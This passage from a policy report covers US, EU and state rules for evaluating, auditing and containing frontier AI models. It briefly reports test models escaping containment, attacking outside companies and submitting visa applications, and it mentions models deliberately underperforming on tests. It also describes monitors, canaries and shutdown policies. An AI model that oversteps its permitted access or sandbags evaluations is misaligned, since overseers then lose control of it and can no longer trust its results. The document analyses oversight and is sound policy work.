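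Several of the practices would have helped in the Irregular cases. Operators should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. They should block all network access except to an approved list of addresses, and route permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. A working list would have stopped an agent from reaching an outside company. Operators should also pay special attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved.

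The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it should not. The agencies say operators should attack their own monitors to test them, and have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails. After an incident, operators should keep the model's weights and the test environment for investigators, then check every layer of containment before restarting. The agencies also recommend outside auditors, and want senior leaders to approve the level of risk before a training run or test begins or resumes. Executives who gave that approval could not easily claim later that a dangerous test was an engineer's decision.

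The guidance is weakest on reporting. Existing legal duties to report cyber incidents still apply, but giving CAISI and the NSA the details specific to AI is voluntary. Companies should inform the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible, which leaves the timing largely to them. A company that delayed because it was still investigating could plausibly claim to have followed the guidance, whereas a fixed deadline would at least let outsiders check whether it had reported on time.

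NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, along similar lines. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may split the guide into one part on cyber incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. More than 400 people attended the workshop behind the plan, where participants warned that agents may do damage faster than human responders can react, which makes automatic shutdown more important than a list of people to call.

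### Is it too early for standards?

Testers already disagree, and a simple shared rule would make some of the reasons visible. If a rule had required them to publish prompts, token budgets and the number of attempts, the American and British reading scores for Llama would still have differed, but anyone comparing them would have seen a likely reason.

Even if standards are delayed, testers can end up with common methods by sharing software such as Inspect. A document that outsiders can comment on seems better than methods set by whoever wrote the software first. Some lawmakers have already acted. The European Union's AI law, for example, gives a formal role to European "harmonised standards".

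There are also strong reasons to wait before setting formal standards. In August 2026 NIST was still asking for help defining testing, evaluation, validation and verification. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* introduces a list of practices that the international network's members accept and questions they have not settled, and it covers only automated tests, the easiest kind to standardise. A formal standard can make an unsettled method look more reliable than it is. It can also set a number that soon becomes misleading, as a token limit based on the network's 2025 exercise on AI agents would have become within a year.

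Training to the test is another problem, and it becomes more tempting if a score decides whether a company can sell its product. Hiding the questions only partly prevents it. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a secret 100-question test on which each would average 80%. If chance affects their scores independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87%. The developer can release that version and advertise its score without having seen any of the questions. Testers can reduce this effect by limiting submissions and replacing the questions regularly. Outsiders still cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, which is also true of the government's classified hacking tests.

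These objections apply mainly to pass marks and fixed sets of questions, and much less to rules about how testers plan and report their work. A requirement to state the sample size and decision rule beforehand would still apply if a better test appeared next year. So would a requirement to give evaluators a minimum level of access. There is the least reason to delay the incident practices, because they mostly adapt established cybersecurity methods, and an operator can block an agent's connection to the internet without understanding why the agent would misuse it. NIST's choice to publish guidance on methods before anyone sets thresholds therefore looks sensible.

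Reporting rules leave the hardest decision, whether to release a model, with the developers. A company can follow every rule, report a large uplift and still release the model. Governments that want to prevent this will have to set a threshold using imperfect tests, and should probably give it an expiry date. If models improve as fast as they did on UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, even an annual review might come too late.

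## How does the European Union make evaluation a legal duty?

Since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it through its AI Office and gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, adds a requirement for outside evaluation that is not in the Act.

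### Which models the duty covers

The Act singles out general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

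The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, which is a sensible use for such a rough measure. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties but not from those for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

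The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a model on general sale if an army also uses it. Member states keep their powers over national security, so the AI Office has no control over an intelligence agency's private tests.

### What Articles 55 and 92 require

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial tests. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

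These rules set no maximum score for a model, and the developer does not need a permit to release it. But under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer has complied if the developer's documents are not enough to show this. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

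The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. With each demand, it must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Britain's institute and CAISI have no such power.

The experts must be independent of the developers. For example, members of the scientific panel cannot work for or have a contract with a developer during their two-year terms, and must declare their interests publicly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

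### How the Code turns the duty into steps

Article 55 leaves a developer to guess which tests are good enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code, published on 10 July 2025, gives a detailed answer. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that looks roughly like this:

1. **Write a framework.** The company explains how it will test its models and what level of risk it will accept. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.

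2. **List the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The company must also look for others.

3. **Test the model.** Testers have to try at least as hard to bring out its abilities as a relevant attacker would. They must also reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms.

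4. **Decide.** The company compares the results with its own limits and adds a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it has to add protections and assess the model again before going ahead.

5. **Report.** The AI Office normally receives a full report by the day of release. It includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look beyond the scores.

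6. **Keep watching.** The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

The fixed reporting deadlines are stricter than the American guidance on escaped agents, which mostly leaves timing to the company.

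American secrecy could limit the fifth step. A company may redact its report where national security law requires it to. If the NSA's classified hacking tests found something alarming, the developer might be unable to tell the AI Office, which would then have to find the problem itself.

### When an outsider has to test

The Code calls for independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to the company's own tests. They must have expertise in the risk and adequate security. They also need enough access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra, though the Code gives 20 days as an example and not a strict minimum.

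Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip the outside test if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other reason to think the model is more dangerous.

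This exception saves work on a minor update or a smaller model, but the reference model does not need to have been tested by outsiders. It can be a model that was on the market before July 2025. It can apparently also be a model that itself used the exception, so a series of small improvements might add up to a large one without an outsider testing any of the models. The company would have to justify each use of the exception to the AI Office.

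The second exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for scheming or biological risks, so companies may need this exception. But a company could also qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

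The Code also provides for outside scrutiny after release. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. Anthropic, which signed the Code, requires its lowest tier of evaluators to get its approval before publishing. It probably could not apply that rule to evaluators given access under this provision.

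### How outside testing got into the Code

Outside testing before release was voluntary at first. OpenAI let the team that later became METR test GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. That July, companies promised the Biden administration that independent experts would do part of their testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also covered outside testing.

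The practice entered the first draft of the EU's code that November. The Decoder reported that signatories would ensure enough independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final version no longer names the AI Office as a tester, but it says much more about what the company should give evaluators.

Basing the Code on existing practice made it easier for companies to sign and gave the drafters some evidence that the steps were feasible. But it also lets companies influence their own obligations through what they choose to do. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of systemic-risk models accept as best. To guard against this influence, it often sets the standard at the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what that standard requires.

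### Who signed, and why

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

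A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission says this reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. The protection is limited, because the Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It could argue that thorough internal tests satisfy Article 55 without an outside evaluator, an argument that a signatory gives up unless it withdraws from the Code.

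### Why the standards are late

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. It would give companies stronger protection than the Code because a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

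Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards. Their members are national standards organisations. Experts on a joint committee, JTC 21, do most of the drafting. Each draft goes out for public comment and a vote by the national members, normally followed by a second, formal vote before publication. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act. Once it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the presumption of conformity takes effect.

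The standards were originally due in April 2025. By October, six drafts were so late that CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish them. They also decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its first vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the first vote would then wait for the next edition. A published standard could therefore contain a mistake that somebody had already pointed out, and companies that followed that standard could still claim the presumption of conformity.

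The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus. But slides in a document from the Council of the EU suggest that the search for consensus was one cause of the delay. The subject was new and complex, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. The standard covers quality management at companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It does not set out how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The standards the Commission requested are for high-risk systems, so developers of frontier models still have to rely on the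 Code or their own methods.

The delay helped persuade the EU to change the law. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave AI in products such as lifts and medical devices until 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed even if the standards are late again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment did not postpone the duties on frontier models, which had already begun.

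There is also a dispute about who writes the standards. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complainant had questioned the Commission about the range of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. The dispute matters more than it would for an ordinary industry standard, because what a public authority presumes to be lawful can depend on a text from these two private bodies.

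### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, restrict a model's sale or order its recall. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

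The first known use of these powers followed attacks that models carried out during tests in 2026. On 9 October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called a meeting of the scientific panel. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, on the panel's advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring of how their models are used. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the writing of the Code's safety chapter, sits on the panel.

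KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that each company had received two requests and replied by 24 November. The Commission asked whether the incidents had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the replies.

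### Does the research exemption protect these tests?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that another article excludes those activities from the whole Act. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot punish a company for what an unreleased model did in a test. Anthropic's January case fits this argument well because it involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A company testing a model already on sale would find the exemption much harder to use.

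A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This would cover the harm, but if the Act applied only from the moment of escape, it is hard to see how the company had already broken a duty to prevent the escape.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent attacking a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose, outside a simulated environment, to check an AI system, so Anthropic could reply that it had meant to run a simulation.

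The Commission probably has a better argument under Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a developer with a systemic-risk model on the market has to consider the dangers it created while building that model, including unsafe tests. The Code also expects companies to manage risks before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the Commission imposes a fine, EU judges may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

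The dates could also complicate enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first cases in late July, days before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties were already a year old. The Commission would have a stronger position on conduct after 2 August, such as how quickly Anthropic reported the January case once staff had found it.

### Objections to the European approach

Evaluation costs money and can delay a release. According to the Code, risk assessment takes "significant investment of time and resources", and a developer that hires a different evaluator for each of the four compulsory risks must negotiate four contracts. But the evaluations can run at the same time, so the minimum delay is closer to four weeks than four months. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help and submit shorter reports. The biggest developers can afford the work, as Anthropic's investment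 with Accenture suggests.

The more serious objection is that the company usually chooses its own evaluator. The Code requires evaluators to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, and the company must explain its choice to the AI Office. But the Code does not ban payment, so the evaluator may still hope for another contract. The AI Office can commission its own evaluation if it distrusts the result. This power should discourage companies from choosing the most convenient evaluators, provided the office uses it occasionally.

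Companies also set their own limits on acceptable risk, as they do under NIST's guidance on misuse, but the Code makes them justify those limits in writing. The case for letting companies choose is that nobody yet has a reliable pass mark to use instead. The Code's drafters knew this, since one of their vice-chairs was Anka Reuel, the Stanford critic of current evaluation methods. Still, the limits will mean little unless the AI Office eventually tells some company that its limit is too lax.

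Political pressure may make that difficult. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the first two known cases concern American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a group of civil society organisations has urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The Act is weakest against models that anyone can download. The Commission can fine the developer and order it to stop offering the model, but it cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. An evaluation of such a model has to happen before release to do much good, but the AI Office normally receives the full report only on release day.

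## Can voluntary audits become American law?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's duty to evaluate frontier models. Six American developers have instead promised the White House that outsiders will check their safety controls. Three states have also passed frontier AI laws, and one of them, Illinois, will require annual outside audits from 2028.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company is supposed to have four layers of checks:

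1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** Staff make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
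4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and make sure the company acts on them.

The outside auditor would check the company's controls, not how dangerous its models are. A model that is extremely good at hacking would not count against a company whose monitoring caught every unauthorised attempt.

The signatories also agreed that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They set no date for this and did not say what would trigger it. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, so his signature is weak evidence that a bill is coming.

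### Deadlines for hiring auditors, but not for audits

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December officials met the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
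| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the accord |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit, publishing a report or fixing the problems an auditor finds. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, receive its first report in 2028 and still meet every deadline.

The order of the steps is also a little odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. A company might be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

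Anthropic and OpenAI may have little left to do by the first deadline. Anthropic already has arrangements with METR and Accenture, OpenAI has its four embedded assessors, and the accord doesn't rule out counting existing arrangements. But these might not cover everything the White House now wants. The accord calls for assessments of a company's controls, while the December statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds broader and more continuous.

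### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies and once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

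The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counting from that meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due. Clayton could therefore review those standards before making his recommendations, but there may be no completed audits by then.

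The main question about model standards is whether existing law is enough or Congress should act. El Cronista reported that Clayton has pointed to finance as an example because regulators there developed risk models with the industry. The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

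The task force is reviewing how companies tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. Michael will build an early-warning system. The leaders have already told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", after a case in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, but the task force has no obvious power to punish anyone. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the accord, which gives no agency the job of supervising compliance.

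### Does the accord work as a standard?

The accord, which Trump calls "morally binding", does not specify what an auditor must test, how to test it or what counts as a failure. It also does not require anyone to publish the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord includes no penalties and no government certification.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected to the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers. The former official wrote that government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards.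 This criticism is mostly right, but it does not mention a firmer sentence near the end of the accord: "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord but objected that it does not define who can carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might give a team of specialists months inside the company, while the other might pay the firm that designed its controls to check a few of them and then advertise a favourable report.

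Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who can audit would probably bring it business. Such rules could also make it harder for a nonprofit like METR to compete, because its kind of testing has no established accreditation. Desai accepts that audit firms need technical evaluators as well as people who understand governance and evidence. Her commercial interest is a reason to be careful about her solution, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

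Supporters see the accord as a shared starting point. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review. Mondaq argues that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, while independent checking can adapt as models change.

This is a good reason to leave out test methods, which are still immature, but a poor reason to leave out rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Accountants have had rules against auditing their own work for decades, and the companies could have borrowed those rules without knowing anything new about AI. They could still adopt them at one of their regular meetings.

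### What state law requires

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's cancelled order. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws target catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

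| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but many duties begin in 2028 |
| Outside evaluation | Developers disclose how they use it | Published safety frameworks must address it | Disclosure, plus an annual independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

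Only California's law was in force in early December 2026. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The disclosure may still put some pressure on it, because customers and journalists can compare its report with those of its competitors.

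New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). However, New York will have more officials to enforce its own. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

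The state is also setting up its own evaluation centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the centre will test advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. That would give New York technical advice from people whose income does not depend on a developer, although the centre may still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

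Neither law requires an outside audit. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require one and have New York license the auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The proposal could also limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

### The bill that California rejected

California nearly had an audit requirement two years earlier. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

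Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also depends on size. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to prevent unreasonable risks, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to explain publicly how they manage those risks. Disclosure is easier to comply with, and a state that cannot yet test frontier models can at least check whether a company has published a document.

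### How the Illinois audit will work

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

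The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict. It assesses the company's internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These terms come from National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

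The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, lets the company pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The company must provide all the material that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its public documents. To protect its secrets, it can make the auditor read these versions on its premises and restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

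The audit mainly tests whether a developer follows its own framework. Suppose the framework promises extra safeguards for any model that takes over a simulated company network in more than half of its attempts. The auditor could check whether the developer ran the test, recorded the result honestly and added the safeguards, but would not have to decide whether half was a sensible limit. A developer could therefore pass with a lax framework, or fail because it occasionally broke a strict one.

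Independence could also be hard to judge. The engrossed text forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. This clearly covers owning shares, but it is less clear whether it would cover a business relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. The published report may worry companies more than the fine, unless redactions remove all the significant findings.

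Illinois passed its law almost three months before the White House signing, so the six companies did not invent the idea of a general audit commitment. Any of them that meets the act's definition of a large frontier developer would have needed an auditor by 2028 anyway, and the accord moves that hiring forward by about a year.

### Who can be an auditor in California?

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires developers to get an audit. Starting 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" audit in California without registering with the state. SB 813 creates a voluntary, higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

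The rules address much of what Desai found missing from the accord. An auditor cannot evaluate its own earlier work, and it cannot take an assignment if a business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company being audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that a covered audit checks controls needed to comply with state law. An audit that a company commissions only to satisfy the White House Accord would apparently not be covered.

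Newsom then issued an executive order on 18 September that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier AI companies, a public version of what METR does at Anthropic.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create a Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some merit, since auditors might eventually have to satisfy different rules in each state. But to register, auditors mostly have to describe their services, qualifications and procedures, and refer to standards such as ISO's and NIST's. That should not be a heavy burden for a firm that can audit a frontier developer. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

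State laws can work almost like national ones because they cover any large developer whose models people can use in the state, and a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and designed its own voluntary framework to match the three states' requirements. It also cites projections that the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold will rise from a handful in 2026 to about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will exempt many of their developers from the audit requirement.

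### Five routes from practice to obligation

A voluntary practice can become binding in several ways, but in the United States only legislation has so far required an outside audit.

| Route | Example | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require outside evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Yes |
| Government purchasing | Order on language models | Signed in July 2025 | No, it concerns accuracy and neutrality |
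| Federal preemption | Executive Order 14365 | Signed in December 2025 | No, and it could weaken state duties |
| Liability | California's SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No, but an audit may help in court |
| Enforcing public promises | FTC investigation of AI companies | Under way | No |

Congress has not passed anything like the Illinois act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. The CAISI bills that made more progress in 2026 would keep testing voluntary.

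Federal guidance could still become binding through Illinois law without a vote in Congress. Under the engrossed text, the state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that has equivalent rules on incident reporting and outside audits. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's rules, but breaking it counts as a violation of the Illinois act. The accord would not qualify in its present form because it has no rules on incident reporting and hardly any on audits, but a later federal document with both could qualify.

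**Government purchasing.** A federal agency could refuse to buy a model that no independent evaluator had tested. Trump has already used purchasing to shape models. His July 2025 order requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). An audit clause could work the same way and would not need a new law. However, it would not affect a developer that did not want government customers, and a later president could drop it.

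**Federal preemption.** A valid federal rule can override a conflicting state one. This can create a national duty if the federal rule sets requirements of its own, but otherwise it only removes the states' requirements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Trump responded that December with Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. That standard is the measure in the order most likely to replace state duties with a federal one.

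The order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, found that it made no meaningful argument for overriding state AI laws. Even a stronger version would probably not affect the Illinois audit, because an auditor who reads a company's records does not change what its model tells users. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) points out that the statement is also not binding.

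Money may be more effective pressure. The order seeks to withhold certain federal broadband funds, estimated at $21 billion nationally, from states with "onerous" AI laws. A state could keep its share by agreeing not to enforce a conflicting law during the grant period, according to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*. If officials decided that the Illinois act was onerous, the state might have to choose between its audits and its broadband money, even if no court had ruled on the act's validity.

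People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, so developers have a reason to collect evidence that they were careful. Under one of California's new laws, an audit can help reduce a developer's liability. This rewards audits without requiring them, but it also gives developers more reason to choose a lenient auditor. California's rules on auditor independence therefore matter even when an audit is voluntary.

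The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the state's audit law, would go further. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report. An agreement with a federal agency could satisfy the publication conditions if it met certain requirements, so a voluntary agreement with CAISI might protect a company in court. That would be a much stronger reason to sign than free advice. But the bill could leave victims without compensation when a developer had been merely careless.

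Insurers could create similar pressure by charging developers less if they have a good audit, or by refusing to cover those without one. The audit would then be a condition of a private contract, and no American rule yet appears to require frontier developers to buy such insurance.

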